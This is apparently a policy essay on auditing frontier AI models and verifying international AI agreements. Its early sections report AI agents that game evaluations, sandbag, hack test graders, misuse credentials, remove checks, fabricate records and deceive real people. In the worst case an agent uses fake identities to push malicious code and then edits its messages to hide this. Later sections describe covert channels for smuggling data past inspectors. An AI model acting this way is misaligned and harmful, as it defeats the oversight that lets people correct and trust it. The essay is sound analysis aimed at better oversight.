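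Evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The true figures may be higher for all models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities.

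A model may behave better when it knows that someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts much less often after learning that the exercise measured its behaviour, while the previous version's behaviour hardly changed.

But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they compared did worse in a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations from real use. The gap was 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

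The explanation seems to be that many models misidentified the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models, and their real cases matched the test only approximately.

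Models can behave better or worse in tests than in use, and the difference varies from one model to the next, so auditors can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. They could approve a dangerous model because a test was too lenient, or keep a safe one off the market because a test confused it.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added road tests to its laboratory tests. An AI auditor could similarly compare her results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Only the developer has those records, so she would need a legal right to see them, with users' identities removed. For an unreleased model, she would have to rely on records of the developer's internal use, which can still be very informative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that the company's pre-release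 tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, then restored limited access.

### When the test does the damage

Most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face in July were apparently looking for information about their own evaluation. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to Biometric Update, the UN's Scientific Panel called the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

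Anthropic's misconfigured tests affected three organisations, and Meta and Google disclosed similar breaches. In the Australian Medicare case, a government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

Outside testers have caused incidents too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two of them disclosed incidents on 4 August. One was AISI, which had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations in ten of those runs.

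In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

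AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most that the models could do. The agents therefore did not escape from a sealed environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

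A test this small also provides little information about individual models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. After nine runs without an unsanctioned action, a model's true rate could still be 28 per cent. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

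An audit mandate would lead to many more tests. If a law required 3,000 runs under AISI's conditions, and agents misbehaved at the same rate, there would be about 250 runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders. Governments should therefore settle the rules on containment before they require audits on a large scale. AISI's experience suggests five:

1. The tester blocks internet access unless there is a specific, written reason to allow it, and then allows only the connections the task needs. AISI now requires such a justification.
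2. Someone, or a monitoring program, watches the test as it runs and can stop it. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but the alert that exposed them came on 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour.
3. The tester checks beforehand that a model can solve the task within the rules.
4. After an incident, the tester promptly tells the people affected and the authorities. AISI contacted GitHub, the site the agents had used, and other affected parties.
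5. An outsider reviews serious incidents. AISI is arranging for METR to do this.

These rules need to apply to private auditors and state institutes as well as developers. The international body that 400 scientists proposed in October could write them.

However, a model in a sealed environment may notice more easily that it is being tested, and an auditor may underestimate what it could do with a real internet connection. The auditor could build a larger and more convincing imitation of the internet, but this would make every audit more expensive. Open internet access should be a last resort, since in AISI's case only a volunteer's suspicion stopped the malicious code.

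### What outsiders have found

Despite these problems, outside testers have repeatedly revealed faults. AISI saw an AI agent try to deceive real people without specific instructions, in a way it had never seen before. METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating and some of what OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

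Outsiders can also compare models from different companies, which developers have little reason to do fairly. Gray Swan, a testing start-up that funds its own public assessments, measured how often models got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The test used only 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra also often recognises tests, so its low rate may not carry over to ordinary use.

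A low rate can also hide a different fault. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of their tasks, and at first took the few exceptions for errors by the grading software. Closer inspection showed that the model had made false statements about the numbers in its solutions.

Developers can find at least as much as outside auditors when they look hard. OpenAI gave auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for faults in its models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. An outsider with a week of black-box access would probably have missed much of this. An outside auditor's main advantage is that she has less reason to keep quiet, provided she is free to publish.

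METR's report on its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR says it did not change its conclusions after the staff's review, but it warns the public not to treat the assessment as formal oversight.

Deeper access helped METR in this case, as OpenAI let it read the model's full written reasoning and use a version without safeguards. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse. But METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they could have learned to hide it. Tests before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to do this. An auditor would need access to the company's internal systems to check whether its monitoring still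 works, perhaps by planting known faults and counting how many it catches.

An auditor who repeats the tests with new tasks each round can see whether the developer has fixed a fault or only trained the model on the old tasks, and can catch changes in behaviour after an update. Repetition does not remove a bias that affects every round, so a model that recognises all the tests could keep passing them.

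### What a certificate could claim

The table sets out what an auditor could honestly certify at the end of 2026.

| Claim | Could an auditor support it? |
|---|---|
| Kestrel can break into a well-defended practice network | Yes, if it did so and the auditor has ruled out errors in the test |
| Kestrel broke in during 4 of 300 runs in a stated set-up | Yes |
| Kestrel breaks in during less than 1% of tasks like those in the test | Yes, after slightly more than 300 clean, independent runs, if it behaves the same way outside tests |
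| Kestrel cannot break into a well-defended network | No; the auditor can only say that she did not get it to |
| Kestrel will not break into other machines in ordinary use | No |
| Kestrel is safe | No |

A law can therefore give more weight to a bad result than to a good one. If Kestrel breaks into the practice network, the regulator has good evidence of a dangerous ability and can demand better safeguards. The developer should first be able to show that a bug or a confusing instruction caused the result, and to have another tester repeat the run. A clean result is weaker evidence. It could be a condition of release, but it should not protect the developer from liability if Kestrel later causes harm.

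The higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would support stronger claims about the company, but even full access would not let an auditor predict everything that a model will do. For now, an honest certificate for Kestrel might read like this:

*In November 2026 an independent auditor gave Kestrel 1.3 a set of 320 different tasks on a sealed practice network, with the developer's standard tools and filters. Kestrel did not enter any machine without permission. People checked a random tenth of the transcripts. At 95 per cent confidence, Kestrel's rate of unauthorised entry on tasks of this kind is below 1 per cent, assuming that the judging software missed nothing and that Kestrel behaves the same way outside tests. The auditor could not confirm either assumption. This certificate lapses if the developer changes the weights, tools or filters.*

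## Can states check each other without exposing secrets?

Suppose a rival government reads Kestrel's certificate. Its officials may accept the arithmetic and still wonder whether the developer has a more dangerous model that it never mentioned, whether customers are really using Kestrel 1.3, and whether anyone ran the 320 tasks at all. A foreign inspector would have to establish three things:

- The developer has declared all its relevant models.
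- The tested model is the one in use.
- The testers ran the test as both sides had agreed.

With a copy of the weights and all the logs, the inspector could settle much of this herself, but her government would then have Kestrel, and the developer's government would never agree to that. Researchers have therefore been looking for ways to convince an inspector while revealing as little else as possible.

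*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND, points out that a state that wants to cheat will do so in the way least likely to be caught. Excellent checks on the tested model therefore achieve little if the state can easily hide another model, and hidden models are the hardest violation to detect.

### Counting chips to find undeclared models

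Since a model is easy to copy and hide, most proposals count the chips that developers need to train one:

1. Each state declares how many AI chips it has and where they are.
2. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install tamper-evident cameras. They return from time to time to make sure that nobody has moved any.
3. Inspectors register new chips at the factory and follow them to a declared data centre.
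4. They check that the declared work accounts for what the chips have been doing.
5. They look for data centres that nobody has declared.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if states let them in. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

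Tracking new chips is also realistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device with that key could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips will need better protection against tampering first.

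Inspectors could check what the chips have been doing through compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the work the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, enough for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer declares 6.5 million and claims the chips were idle for the rest. Busy chips use more power than idle ones, so an inspector can test this claim with power meters. But if her estimate could be off by 5 per cent of the site's capacity, the developer could hide 360,000 chip-hours, equal to 500 chips working all month.

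Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's secrets are safe.

Hidden data centres are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to miss it, measuring size in Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. The table combines their findings with a rough calculation of how long each site would take to train a model, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

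| H100s at the site | What an outsider could see | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment for such a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
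| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites can usually pick out undisguised sites with 10,000 or more chips. The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from a single image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, and there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better.

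A state could also disguise a larger site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it could build underground, pump the heat into a lake, or put the data centre inside a power plant so that its electricity use attracts no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records help, but they leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total.

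A chip register would let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, so they would need to search only for chips made before the register began. Each year without a register adds to the number they would have to find, which is a reason to start one before any treaty.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Kestrel's developer could submit a well-behaved version for testing and then sell a different one. To prevent this, researchers propose using cryptographic fingerprints, also known as hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one of Kestrel's weights, the hash changes, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The check would have five steps:

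1. The developer calculates the hash of Kestrel's weights and gives it to the inspector.
2. The auditor tests only a copy with that hash.
3. While customers use Kestrel, a device on the data centre's cables calculates hashes of everything that goes in or out. It sends only the hashes to the inspector, and the developer keeps the full records.
4. The inspector picks some hashes at random. The developer takes the matching records to a secured facility, where a computer recalculates the hashes. If the developer has altered a record, its hash will no longer match.
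5. The facility gives the recorded requests to the tested copy of Kestrel. If it produces the same answers, the developer was using the tested model.

Hashes are standard technology, but the device in the third step is only a design, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Because each side would fear that the other had tampered with the electronics, the design uses optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that copy the light in a cable. The developer can see everything sent to the inspector and confirm that it consists only of hashes.

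The device also overwrites some of the technical labels on each packet of data with random numbers to remove hidden messages. If either side alone chose these numbers, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The parts exist, but nobody has tested them together. A software simulation of part of the design handled 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre link typically carries 100,000.

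### Why the same model can give different answers

Running the same model twice can produce slightly different results, which complicates replay. Chips round their sums, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such sums, and small differences can change its choice of the next word.

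One solution is to accept small differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the inspector repeats the run with the same random numbers and measures how far the answers diverge. The test reliably detects when a provider has replaced a model with a cheaper, compressed version, using no more than 300 tokens (word fragments). The software is public.

But a dishonest developer could exploit the tolerance. If it secretly trained a second model in the monitored data centre, it could smuggle the model out by hiding data in tiny variations in Kestrel's answers, at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 million bits per second, according to Cankaya and colleagues. At that rate, the developer could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, since it assumes that the chips run at full capacity and that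 the developer controls every answer.

An exact replay would leave nowhere to hide this data. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the developer records a few details, including the type of chip, the software versions, and how many requests the chip handled at once. With these fixed, the results were identical down to the last bit, except in some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

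Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspector would not need to trust the developer's hardware. But Cankaya tested it mostly on parts of one small model with 4 billion parameters, and ran the whole model only as a further check. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so an inspector might be able to afford to check only a small sample this way.

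The inspector could also check a calculation without repeating all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, much as it commits to a record with a hash. The inspector then picks a few values and checks that each follows from those in the previous layer.

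Inspectors might also want to replay parts of the training to confirm that the developer made Kestrel as it claims. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which chips periodically save a copy of the weights and send its hash to the inspector's server. The inspector can later repeat the training between two saved copies and compare the results. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake a plausible training record, so this method needs further tests.

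### Fifty-nine checks

An inspector doesn't need to replay everything. If a fraction p of the developer's records are false and she checks k of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose 5 per cent of the records are false and an inspector checks 59 at random. Each check has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a true record, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the developer, whether there are a million records or a billion. As with test runs, rarer faults take more checks. If only 1 per cent of the records are false, she needs about 300 checks for the same chance.

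This works well against large-scale cheating, such as secretly giving one customer in twenty an untested model. It is much weaker against a rare but serious violation. If Kestrel 2 attacks a hospital in a single session and the developer falsifies that one record out of a million, 59 checks have a 0.006 per cent chance of finding the false record.

The formula covers only declared sites. Suppose the developer has a second, undeclared data centre where Kestrel 2 breaks into foreign networks for an intelligence service. Every record at the declared site is true, so p is zero and the chance of finding a false one is 1 − 1⁵⁹, or zero. Checking every record there would not reveal the second site, because its records are not among them. The inspector can discover it only by looking for its chips, its electricity use or the people who work there.

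### Testing where neither side can copy

The remaining question is whether the testers ran the test as agreed. The developer wants to keep Kestrel's weights secret, and the inspector wants to do the same with her test questions. Baker and colleagues describe a secured facility that could protect both:

1. The inspector supplies the computers and guards them, so she knows that they run the test honestly.
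2. The developer controls the surrounding room. It blocks radio signals, watches the operators and searches people as they leave.
3. Both sides examine the program that will run the test.
4. The developer brings Kestrel's weights and the inspector brings her questions, both encrypted. A computer checks that the weights have the declared hash.
5. The program runs the test and releases only a short result.

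Keeping the result short protects the weights. If Kestrel takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a 1,000-character report can hold only about a billionth of it, so even a dishonest inspector could not smuggle out much.

However, a short result may not be enough for a good behavioural audit, because auditors usually need the transcripts to notice that a test was faulty. Baker and colleagues suggest that people or AI agents could investigate inside the facility, but acknowledge that people make it harder to keep secrets. The two sides could let the auditor read everything inside if she takes nothing out and the developer reviews her report, though a rival government might not trust a report that the developer had edited.

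A cheaper option is to protect the secrets with Confidential Computing, a feature some AI chips already have. It runs an approved program on encrypted data and signs the result. AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

Relying on these chips against a hostile state would be risky. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw once the chips are sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the gap between commercial security and what a treaty would need as "substantial" but narrowing.

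### What is ready and what is not

| Method | What it could establish | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips a declared site has | Inspectors could start now, with permission |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use; unreliable below about 10,000 chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of violation | In use in other fields; effectiveness for AI unclear |
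| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips did undeclared work | Design, with unsolved problems |
| Hash of the weights | That two copies of a model are identical | Standard technology |
| Approximate replay | That answers came from the declared model | Public prototype |
| Exact replay | The same, with almost no room to hide data | Prototype, with one small model tested in full |
| Device that hashes all traffic | That nobody has altered the records | Design |
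| Confidential Computing | That a test ran on the right model | On sale and piloted; probably not secure against states |
| Jointly secured facility | The same, with less trust in the chips | Design |

Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of the methods they studied would need years of research, but argued that access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who may walk through a data centre and count chips doesn't need chips that report their own location. If a government refuses to admit inspectors, verification would have to wait until the technology is developed.

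Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: one uses security features in the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. If a cheating state had a 50 per cent chance of escaping each of three independent checks, it would have a 12.5 per cent chance of escaping all three. But in practice, one failure could weaken several checks at once. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

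People are still the most readily available source of information. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might report a violation. Hiding a data centre also creates new witnesses. For example, a state that wanted to build one underwater would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how. But a secret project could use a small, closely watched team, and AI systems are taking over more of the engineering.

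Nuclear arms control offers some encouraging precedents, and Baker and colleagues take several of them from a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker. Host governments have constantly escorted inspectors for decades, so a state can admit foreigners without letting them move around freely. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have helped the other side choose targets. A list of data centres seems less sensitive. The study also shows that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so an AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too. Countries without large intelligence services would then have to trust those that have them.

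A 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance*, also proposes monitoring traffic at the edge of a data centre, and Cankaya and colleagues developed their device partly from this idea. In June 2026 they were still encouraging others to build a first demonstration. A government that wanted to be ready for a treaty could pay for one now, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a single data centre.

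### Internal, military and open-weight models

Some models never reach the public. A developer might use Kestrel 2 only to design its successor, so inspectors who tested the company's public products would miss it. Chip counts and compute accounting could still reveal it, because it needs chips like any other model. Monitoring the data centre's cables is less effective, because the results of months of secret research may fit in a short message.

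Cankaya and colleagues show how a developer could send such a message by pretending that a chip had failed. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, about 96 fail unexpectedly each day. The developer could convey up to 13 bits with each fake failure by choosing exactly when an answer breaks off. That comes to about 1,250 bits a day, or roughly 150 characters, which is far too little to steal a model but enough to describe a new training trick.

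Military systems are harder to check because governments are unlikely to let a rival inspect them. But if a treaty exempts military data centres, a state can move any forbidden project into one. Baker and colleagues suggest a treaty could restrict the use of weapons data in training large military models, but note that small models may be good enough for many military purposes.

States might compromise by letting inspectors examine the cables between chips without seeing the calculations. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links can carry text, so the chips can still answer questions with a finished model, but they can't carry the huge amounts of data that a large training run requires. By checking the cables at a military site, an inspector could confirm that nobody was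 training a large new model there without learning what the existing models do. This also means she could not tell whether one of them was attacking hospitals.

Open-weight models are the easiest to test because inspectors can download the weights and don't need a secured facility or the developer's permission. They are also the hardest to control, because anyone can retrain a model and run the new version on a few chips at home. The new version will have a different hash and may behave differently. Baker and colleagues offer methods mainly for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

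### When training needs fewer chips

These checks become harder as developers learn to train models with less computing power. A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and others at MIRI published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Satellites would probably miss a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which could complete such a run in about a month. The treaty would also require monitoring of groups of as few as 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Such a group is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably detect, so the treaty would depend on registering almost every chip.

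A higher limit would be easier to verify. A 10²⁶-operation run would take 10,000 chips more than nine months, which gives inspectors time to notice the site and employees time to report it. But governments would have to revise the limit as training methods improved, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to do so as often as every couple of months. Each time governments lowered the limit, inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

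Developers are also learning to spread training across many locations. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each, too small for satellites to detect reliably, could together carry out a large run. They therefore prefer tracking individual chips to searching for buildings. Even a complete register of AI chips might eventually fail if developers could use ordinary gaming hardware, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave such hardware out of their analysis.

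Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent secret training forever, but think verification could give governments time to prepare. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in less than seven. Governments could slow this down by limiting chip production, at great economic cost. Otherwise, they would have those few years to repair the hospital networks that Kestrel 2 can break into before many more groups could secretly train a similar model.

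## Will the United States and China agree, and what can others do without them?

Inspectors can count chips only where a government lets them in, and most frontier developers work in the United States and China. By early December 2026 neither government had accepted an international rule that would open its developers' models to outside tests. The two had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the American side expected that they would also compare methods for testing models. Neither step mandates audits, so other governments have to decide how much they can do without the United States and China.

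### What the United States refuses

The Trump administration argues that binding rules would slow down the United States, which it sees as the leader in AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump put that lead at one to two years and told reporters he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported talks with China but wrote that they must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

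Trump's remarks in November were harder to interpret. At the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reported that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two remarks are compatible if Trump objects to foreign control of American companies rather than to all control.

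The administration's actions fit that explanation. Its June order to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models also affected close allies in Europe, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). It blocked AISI, the British institute, from getting early access to American models, and lifted the block in October. In both cases American officials used the kind of power over developers that they do not want an international agency to have.

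The United States also stayed out of the year's two main declarations. It did not sign Stubb and Støre's Call in September. Stanciuc reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, took part in Macron's meeting in November, but that his government did not sign the Paris Call either. The Paris Call had so many qualifiers that it would have required very little of the United States. The administration seems to dislike even voluntary texts when other governments have written them, although it was happy to write its own.

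A later president could take a different view, but a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, and the next president can usually abandon them just as easily. Other governments would have more reason to trust an American commitment if Congress had written it into law.

### What China supports

China's official position is more favourable to testing and to the UN. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, China called for a testing system based on a model's level of risk and supported UN discussions about an international institution. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut other countries off from supplies. China could therefore support much of what a UN agency would do, but it would object to a coalition that enforced standards by withholding chips.

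China did not sign Stubb and Støre's Call, even though the institution they want would be at the UN. Supporting the UN in general is easier than letting its inspectors into a data centre.

In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the members. The founding agreement commits them to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that about eight months earlier, Xi Jinping had told the APEC summit in South Korea that the organisation could set rules for governing AI. But Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no power to test a model, inspect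 a data centre or penalise a member.

WAICO might still matter for audits. Kazakhstan joined it in July and signed Stubb and Støre's Call in September, so a government can join both. If WAICO adopted a test that other countries also used, its members could exchange results with them.

China has also rejected a slowdown in AI development. The Star reported that at the end of August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology. The post also criticised Anthropic for not giving China access to its most powerful models. A country that is behind has reason to distrust a pause, because the leader would keep its lead. An audit that let development continue would be less threatening, as long as foreign auditors did not learn how the models worked.

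China already requires tests at home. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public an AI service able to influence public opinion has had to assess it and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment:

1. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions. They cover 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy.
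2. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model. At least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable.
3. The testers check the model's refusals. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.
4. The developer submits the results, and the regulator can test the model itself before accepting the filing.

By March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. Unlike American law, it makes tests compulsory and sets a pass mark. But the developer may assess its own model, and the questions are mostly about what a model says. Kestrel could answer 950 of 1,000 questions acceptably and still break into other people's computers. A model that the company used only internally would be exempt.

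The Chinese government could add a hacking test to this procedure without creating a new regulator. Accepting a foreign auditor's result would be much harder, because China has not joined the International Network and would need a reason to trust the foreign testers.

### What the two have agreed with each other

In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear what kind of incident would justify a call or what information each side would provide.

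Suppose Kestrel runs on servers in Virginia and breaks into a Chinese power company while doing an unrelated job. Chinese engineers see an attack coming from American computers and may take it for sabotage. American officials could use the channel to explain that an AI agent had gone wrong, which servers it ran on and when they had shut it down. China might not believe them, but a report from an auditor both sides trusted would make the explanation more convincing. The channel therefore gives both governments a modest reason to want such auditors.

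After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A phone line between the two governments therefore does not guarantee that anyone will answer. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so both governments would need staff on duty at all times with permission to talk.

On 10 November, Bessent went further than the September agreement, saying he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American and Chinese testers could, for example, explain how they build a sealed practice network without revealing the test questions or handing over a model. If both later used the same method, each could at least understand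 the other's results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The table shows what came out of the autumn's talks.

| Subject | Who announced it | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue and incident channel (September) | Both governments, in writing | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Exchange of testing practices (10 November) | Bessent, as something he expected | Whether it has happened |
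| Coordination on safety risks, with AI under human control (19 November) | China, in its account of the meeting | Any practical step |
| Human involvement in military decisions (19 November) | Bessent, in a television interview | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |
| "Reasonable" safety regulations (19 November) | Trump, in an interview | Which rules, and whether they would be national or joint |

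Bessent presented the military agreement as a major achievement, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, VOA reported. By contrast, the White House put in writing in November 2024 that President Biden and Xi had agreed to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more decisions but is vaguer. An officer who approves a hundred computer recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may not have time to question any. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must remain in human hands.

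China's account of the meeting was also brief. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The report does not mention testing methods. The White House had announced in September that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Global Times still called it artificial intelligence in November.

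Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Sputnik's summary contains no commitment on AI, which suggests that the leaders were not ready to agree in writing on AI as they did on nuclear war, a danger they have all understood for decades.

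### Why chips get in the way

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Treasury Secretary Bessent was leading the talks on AI safety while his department worked on the rule.

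China objected and threatened countermeasures. It can retaliate by restricting minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

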